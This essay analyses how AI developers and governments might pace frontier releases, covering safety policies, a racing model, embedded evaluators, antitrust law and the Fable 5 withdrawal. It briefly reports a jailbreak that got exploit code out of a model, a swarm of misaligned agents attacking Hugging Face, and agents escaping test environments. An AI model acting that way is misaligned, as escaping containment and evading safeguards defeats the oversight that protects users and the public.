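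A promise with this kind of exception is a conditional commitment. Anthropic adopted one in stages. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global disaster. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

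In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to stop. Its new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders judge both that it is ahead of the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced on.

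Google DeepMind's condition is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some of its measures to the whole industry and wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Developer and version | If a rival has weaker safeguards | Limits on using the exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its own for the capability concerned | Confirm the change, announce it, add no meaningful risk, stay above the rival |
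| Anthropic, February 2026 | It need not stop alone | It still promises to delay if it leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt some of its own measures | No set procedure |

These clauses rest on the argument that a developer who pauses alone may only give rivals the lead. Withholding a model prevents little crime if criminals can already use a rival's model that lacks safeguards. The developer may also lose the ability to study the newest dangers, which appear first in the newest models.

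The argument is sound for misuse but not for harm that a model causes by itself, because each model capable of such harm adds risk whatever other developers do. If OpenAI applies its condition about overall risk strictly, it should rule out using the clause for models that pose this danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

Critics also object that each firm can cite another to justify weakening its safeguards. Suppose three developers protect their models at levels 9, 8 and 3 on a ten-point scale, and the two careful ones have OpenAI's clause. Both may drop to just above 3. They can't go lower by citing each other, because each has promised to stay above the developer it cites. The clause therefore prevents a spiral between careful firms, but the least careful firm still determines how far the others can drop. Preventing the spiral also depends on accurate measurement.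 If each careful firm overrates its own safeguards by a point, each can sincerely believe it is the more careful one while they take turns going lower.

A developer could also promise to wait for as long as its rivals wait, and to speed up if they speed up.

### How the threat of a race can prevent one

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms would keep such a promise without a contract or a government to enforce it. In the earlier two-developer example, each firm decided once and could not respond to the other's choice. In their model, the firms choose their speed at every moment and can respond to each other indefinitely.

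Each firm develops at a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race. Safety, which includes both alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than a race. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays level with safety or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits permanently. Before a disaster,

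a firm's profit = e^(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability)

so its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = ½, but don't specify the unit of time. If the unit is ten years, a firm developing at full speed adds 20 percent a year to its profit, a rival doing so takes away 10 percent, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. In the simplest version, the yearly danger λ, set here at 9 percent, is the same however far a firm is ahead of safety.

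If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 − 10 = 10 percent a year. If both pace, they grow half as fast, by 5 percent, but without danger. A firm's future is then worth this many years of its current profit:

Both pace: 1 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00

Both race: 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45

Suppose each firm paces for as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever speeds up. If the other would notice at once, a firm that speeds up exchanges a future worth 4.00 for one worth 3.45, so it keeps to the safe pace. The threat works when

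λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing, here 5 percent a year. If the danger is smaller than that, the firms prefer a race to joint pacing, so the prospect of a race deters neither of them.

There is also an upper threshold, (1 − g) × α, which is 10 percent here. Above it, racing forever is no longer stable, because a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both stable. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race, although both would earn more by pacing. In this range, an agreement could help just by changing what each firm expects of the other.

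### Why secrecy makes cheating pay

This reasoning assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, but internal deployment hides it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can race in secret throughout the lag. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but both firms are then moving at top speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

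Suppose the danger is 6 percent a year. With a lag of six months, a firm that cheats can expect a future worth 3.94 years of profit, slightly less than the 4.00 it gets by pacing. With a lag of two years it can expect 4.16, so it cheats. The longest lag at which both firms still pace depends heavily on the danger:

| Yearly danger ahead of safety | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
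|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | None; both race |
| 6% | 4.00 | 3.85 | About 10 months |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | About 6 years |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Any |

The AI market moves much faster than this example. A firm that stands still in the example loses 0.1 log points of profit a year to a racing rival, while a frontier model on OpenRouter loses about 2.8 log points of revenue share a year, mostly to rivals. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, about one month in the second row and seven months in the third. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did, which would be too long for the second row at those rates.

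When growth is faster, the danger must also be greater before firms will hold back. If every rate in the model is ten times as high, racing adds 50 percentage points a year to profit growth, so two purely profit-seeking firms hold back only if the danger exceeds 50 percent a year. Even among executives who worry about AI, few would put it that high.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would pace at a lower level of danger. Faster safety research would also lower the threshold, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If safety in the original example advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the thresholds would fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 2 and 4 percent.

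The model has only two firms, which agree about how great the danger is. With more firms, one that sees little danger could start a race that the others would have avoided. The result about secrecy should still apply, since any firm has more to gain from cheating if it takes longer to get caught.

### Letting outsiders in

Dario Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, starts with verification. Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He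 thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
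- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, it announced that six METR staff had such access and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

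OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay its report.

Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as an example of how a developer could shorten the lag, since evaluators can reveal internal progress before release. But a rival can respond only to what it learns. If evaluators discover in March that a developer has broken its promise and publish in June, the developer has had a three-month head start. A company will also want to redact information about what its unreleased model can do.

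A short, frequent statement might therefore do more to keep rivals waiting than a long report. Evaluators could state each month whether the company had kept its published limits, without revealing anything about the model. They could certify Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research in this way. A limit on "unchecked progress" would be much harder to certify until somebody defined how to measure it.

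METR's presence at both companies makes it easier to hold them to the same standard. But six people can't watch every training run at a large developer, so they depend on its records and on staff who are willing to talk to them. Pacing between several companies would also need comparable access at all of them, since access to one developer's laboratory gives no assurance about what another is doing.

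### The White House Accord

The US government has endorsed outside checks without requiring them. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

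The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

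The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

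Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The resemblance is only partial, because an auditor who visits once a year satisfies the third layer, and the reports go to the company's own board. The reports are useful because a board can stop a dangerous training run, but rivals learn nothing from them. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops models or when it releases them. The accord could make each signatory somewhat safer without giving any of them a reason to believe the others are waiting.

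The regular meetings may matter more, because competitors can use them to write common tests. They also bring together companies already defending a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Why the agreement itself may be illegal

In the two-developer example, each firm earned more if both tested than if neither did. Companies that fix prices also gain by acting together, so an agreement to test could raise antitrust questions. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious violations, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which asks whether it does competition more harm than good.

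A safety motive is a weak defence in a US antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended its rule against competitive bidding on price by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because a defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is itself dangerous. AI developers who agreed to delay releases because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

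Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, on 18 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege the companies formed an illegal pact largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They argue that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would get less for their money.

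The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Essays and supportive posts are not an exchange of promises, and nobody named a date or a speed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models within the next ten weeks. But courts can infer a secret understanding when rivals signal publicly and then act alike, so there is still some risk. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

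The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide for itself to slow down. That is enough for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which only watch each other and respond. A developer could publish its own rule, such as four weeks of testing after every final version, and let others copy it. It could add that it will keep the rule only while named rivals do the same, so that it doesn't have to wait while they go ahead. But that condition is also the part most likely to interest a court, because it makes the statement begin to look like an invitation to collude.

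### What the authorities have said

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later asked both Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

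Washington's response has been mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Other senators were more open to the idea, and some had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

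Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. One contributor warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that competition agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its contributors, so their answers can't be taken as representative of the profession.

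Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true for research and testing, but much less likely for an agreement on release dates, the part of pacing that companies find hardest to do alone.

EU law is more explicit about both the prohibition and the defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. A joint delay might meet the consumer benefit condition if it prevented serious harm to users. The companies would have more trouble showing that the restriction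 was necessary, because they would have to show that they could not have tested properly without an agreement.

A case about cars shows which kinds of cooperation between rivals the European Commission allows. In July 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and talks on the fluid's quality. The case also shows a risk of safety talks between rivals, since these carmakers used technical meetings to avoid having to improve.

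### Sharing results and fixing dates

The same distinction gives developers a rough guide to what they can discuss. How risky a form of cooperation is depends mainly on whether it reveals or restricts what a competitor will do next:

| Form of cooperation | What it does to competition | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test methods and results | Lets anyone compare models | Low |
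| Warning rivals about a new attack or fault | Reveals a technical fact, but no plans | Low if the talks stay on the danger |
| Common minimum tests, run when each model is ready | Stops companies from saving time by testing less | Moderate |
| Telling rivals planned release dates | Removes uncertainty about their next move | High |
| Agreeing on release dates or a maximum pace | Stops companies from competing to be earlier | Highest |

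In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, which belong in the first row. Such exchanges can reduce the pressure to rush only indirectly, by letting customers see which developer has been careless.

Shared minimum tests are the most promising compromise. If every developer runs the same four weeks of tests on its final version, none can gain a month by skipping them. The developer that finishes training first still releases first, so developers still have an incentive to build a better model. An agreement that nobody releases before a fixed date, such as 1 March, would remove that incentive and protect developers that are running late.

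Established companies could still abuse a test standard to raise their rivals' costs, or to add weeks of testing that reveal no new dangers. Regulators would have less reason to object if an open standards body wrote the tests, outside experts could challenge them, and developers could use faster methods that produce the same evidence. Requiring a fixed number of weeks is therefore riskier than requiring developers to answer a list of questions before release.

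Verification can raise a similar problem. If METR told Anthropic when OpenAI intended to release a model, the two companies could be unlawfully exchanging information through METR, even if they never spoke to each other. A public statement that each company had passed the agreed tests would reveal nothing about its next launch.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Ferguson suspected that developers want barriers that will "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If the companies with the best models agree to improve them more slowly, they keep their customers for longer and spend less on training. Buyers get weaker models than competition would have given them. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage",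 which would appeal to a company that is ahead.

Who benefits depends on whom the limit applies to. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety waits for it. A limit on the frontier therefore erodes the leader's advantage. Anthropic's promise of February 2026 similarly applies only when the company believes it is ahead. A rule that slowed all developers by the same proportion would preserve their order, and a licence too expensive for newcomers would strengthen the leaders.

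This reply answers only part of the objection. In the model, the two firms move at the same speed once they are level, and no newcomer ever appears. The model counts only the firms' profits and leaves out what customers lose from slower progress. Pacing can be more profitable for both firms because it prevents a disaster, but an ordinary cartel is also more profitable for its members, so higher profits alone don't show which kind of agreement the firms have made.

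Amodei's plan also includes seeking cooperation with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The charge of self-protection is weak if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, because the Americans lose part of their lead. It is stronger if the controls also hold the Chinese developers back, because the American companies can then slow down with much less fear of being overtaken.

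A more convincing agreement would leave smaller developers free to catch up, set no terms on prices or customers, and expire unless somebody outside the industry renewed it. It would also have to specify what safety work the companies would do with the extra time, so that outsiders could check whether they had done it. Companies that only wanted less competition would have little reason to accept those terms.

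## How can governments move a release date?

Developers that can't safely agree on a delay because of antitrust law may still wait together if a government requires it. What the wait costs a developer depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. In the two-developer example, where a failure costs a developer 100, a government could require six weeks of testing from both developers or from only one:

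| Rule | A earns | B earns | Chance that at least one model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; both release now | 60 | 60 | 19% |
| Only A must test | 38 | 90 | 12% |
| Both must test | 68 | 68 | 4% |

A rule that covers both developers leaves each of them 8 better off, which neither could achieve alone. A rule that covers only A leaves A 22 worse off and B 30 better off, and achieves about half of the safety gain. B therefore has much more to gain from getting officials to restrict only A than from supporting a rule for everyone.

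Based on the average rate of decline in the OpenRouter data, a developer that holds a finished model for 30 days while its rivals carry on could start with about 26 percent less revenue share. If its rivals also wait 30 days, it would face the same competition as it would have without the delay, and would mainly postpone a month of sales.

If developers continue their research while they wait, a 30-day delay before each release would keep customers a month behind, but the gap wouldn't grow from one model to the next. American developers' models are four to seven months ahead of the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, in hacking ability. The delay would shorten that lead by between a seventh and a quarter, but only once.

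A required wait of the same length for every developer can burden some more than others. A wait of up to a month would not delay a developer that already tests its final version for that long, but a start-up with a single product may have no other income while it waits. If the wait begins when a developer submits a model, developers will rush to submit, and some will send an unfinished version to save time. Starting the wait only once the final version is submitted would prevent this.

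### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

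The order counts the 30 days for review back from the release to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait much longer. News reports, including PBS's, described it as a review before public release. The review need not cause a delay if it overlaps with the developer's own work, such as the six weeks of internal use before Claude Mythos Preview went to partners.

The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required either without authority from Congress. But under a voluntary scheme, a developer that tests alone gives up 22 in the example, so it will take part only if it expects its rivals to do the same, or expects trouble if it refuses. The Commerce Department gave developers good reason to expect trouble ten days after the order.

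### How Fable 5 left the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, before the new review process existed. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the model's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic.

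On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

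Accounts differ on what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

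At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied even inside the United States, because export law treats giving technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

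In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. It argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over such narrow findings, nearly all releases would stop. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

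Anthropic gave its technical answer on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

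If those tests are right, attackers could get everything in Amazon's report elsewhere, even with Fable 5 withdrawn. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic ran the tests and had shown Moussouris the report. Officials could reasonably have worried that a method that had bypassed the filters once might unlock something worse. That worry was a good reason to test further but a poor reason to set a 90-minute deadline, unless officials knew something they have not disclosed.

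Distrust of Anthropic probably contributed as much as the finding did. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to.

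Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". The dispute made a neutral explanation for the June order harder to believe without published reasons, though it doesn't show that the order was retaliation.

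### Who raised the alarm

Amazon competed with Anthropic, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company, supplied some of its chips and sold its models to cloud customers. The shutdown hurt Amazon as an investor and as a distributor, so the warning was probably not meant to damage Anthropic. Jassy also told Bessent that other developers' models were a concern, which suggests he wasn't trying to single out Anthropic. If Jassy expected the shutdown, the harm to Amazon would make his warning especially credible, but Herrera and Nolan could not establish that he did.

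The motives of the other five companies are harder to judge because Axios did not name them. Some may have been customers worried about their own security, and others may have been rivals that stood to gain from Anthropic's absence, as B does in the table. A government that acts on such calls should at least record who called, what evidence they gave and what they sell.

### The return, and what it cost

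Commerce let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that stopped Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

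Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. These commitments cover much of what was voluntary under the June order.

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. At the average OpenRouter rate, a model that falls 19 days behind its rivals returns with about 17 percent less revenue share. Fable 5's actual loss may have been smaller, because the government was also holding back OpenAI's next model during those weeks.

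Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so a regulator should not adopt it unchanged. But if officials had had a scale like this in June, they could have told Anthropic which result worried them and what would end the ban.

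### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first such request the US government had made before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

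On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best way to release the model broadly within weeks.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

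The official may have been right legally, since nobody had issued an order against OpenAI. But when the company agreed to the limits, Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks with no known return date, and it is hard to refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product.

OpenAI's model waited 13 days for general release, compared with 19 for Fable 5. This weakens the claim that the administration was simply favouring OpenAI, though it still treated the two companies differently. OpenAI had previewed its model to officials for a month and could plan a staged launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. This was partly because Amazon's finding came after Fable 5's launch.

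### A licence without published terms

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created it, but that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June.

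The description fits June and July well. It is harder to say whether it still fits, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were still refusing to release information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Observers can't answer these questions by looking at later releases, because a secret review that goes smoothly leaves no public evidence.

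A proper licence would give developers more protection than they had in June. It would normally come with published conditions, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The legal authorities it relied on were not designed for models that people use over the internet, and courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. Anthropic negotiated its return to the market in less than three weeks, and a court ruling could easily have taken longer. A developer that is losing customers every week has little reason to wait for a ruling, even if it expects to win.

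### What the European Union can do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

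The EU AI Act lets developers release a model without the European Commission's approval, but they must meet published duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The Commission can step in if they don't. The same rules cover American, Chinese and European developers that sell in the EU, so a strict rule doesn't favour any of them as long as the Commission enforces it evenly.

The maximum fine for a large company is about 3 percent of its annual revenue, or eleven days' worth. A developer that cared only about profit could gain by launching early and paying the fine if the launch raised that year's revenue by more than 3 percent. The power to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people is a stronger deterrent, though removing it would not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

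By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used the Act to delay or withdraw a model. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. The Act may therefore be weakest against harm that a model does before its release.

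Other European laws have delayed AI products. Google opened Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because the Irish privacy regulator wanted more information first. In 2026, the clearest delay for Europeans came from the US government, whose June order cut them off from Fable 5 along with everyone else. When the order ended, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would get access. The European Commission had announced an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos on 1 June, according to PPC Land.

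### Secret knowledge and equal rules

Amodei has proposed a system that would act earlier than the EU's. In an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they carry passengers. The four approaches differ in when they apply and whom they bind:

| Approach | When it applies | Basis for a decision | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
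| US export-control order, June 2026 | After release | Not published | One developer |
| US voluntary framework | Before partners get the model | Classified hacking test | Developers that take part |
| EU AI Act | Mostly after release | Published duties | Every developer selling in the EU |
| Amodei's proposal | Before release | Outside tests of four risks | Every developer above a threshold of computing power |

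Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would also require protections against political favouritism, though the essay doesn't specify them.

A government review can use information that no developer has. The NSA, for example, may know which hackers are preparing an attack and which public systems are still unprotected. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level would have to go through the administration so that the security agencies could first strengthen their defences. This is a legitimate reason for a short wait. But the length of the wait depends on the agencies' progress as well as the model's danger, so without a time limit, a developer could lose months because an agency was slow to update its computers.

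Officials can publish the rules of the review while keeping the test questions secret. Developers need to know which kinds of model it covers, how long it can take, what happens after a bad result and who hears appeals. Keeping these rules secret does little for security and makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

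Similar rules could limit lobbying by competitors, who gain when a government raises only their rivals' costs. After a company reports a jailbreak, the government's own testers could try the same prompts on other models before acting. If weaker models on sale give the same answers, the government has little reason to withdraw only one. An emergency might justify suspending a model at once, but the suspension could end after two weeks unless the tests have confirmed the danger.

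Even a fair American rule doesn't bind developers abroad. A 30-day wait would leave American companies ahead of their Chinese rivals, but an unpredictable ban can do lasting damage in less time. According to an article in Lawfare, the June order showed foreign businesses that relying on American AI is itself a risk, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese or open models. Singapore's national model already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. The order also shut out people the American laboratories depend on, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad.
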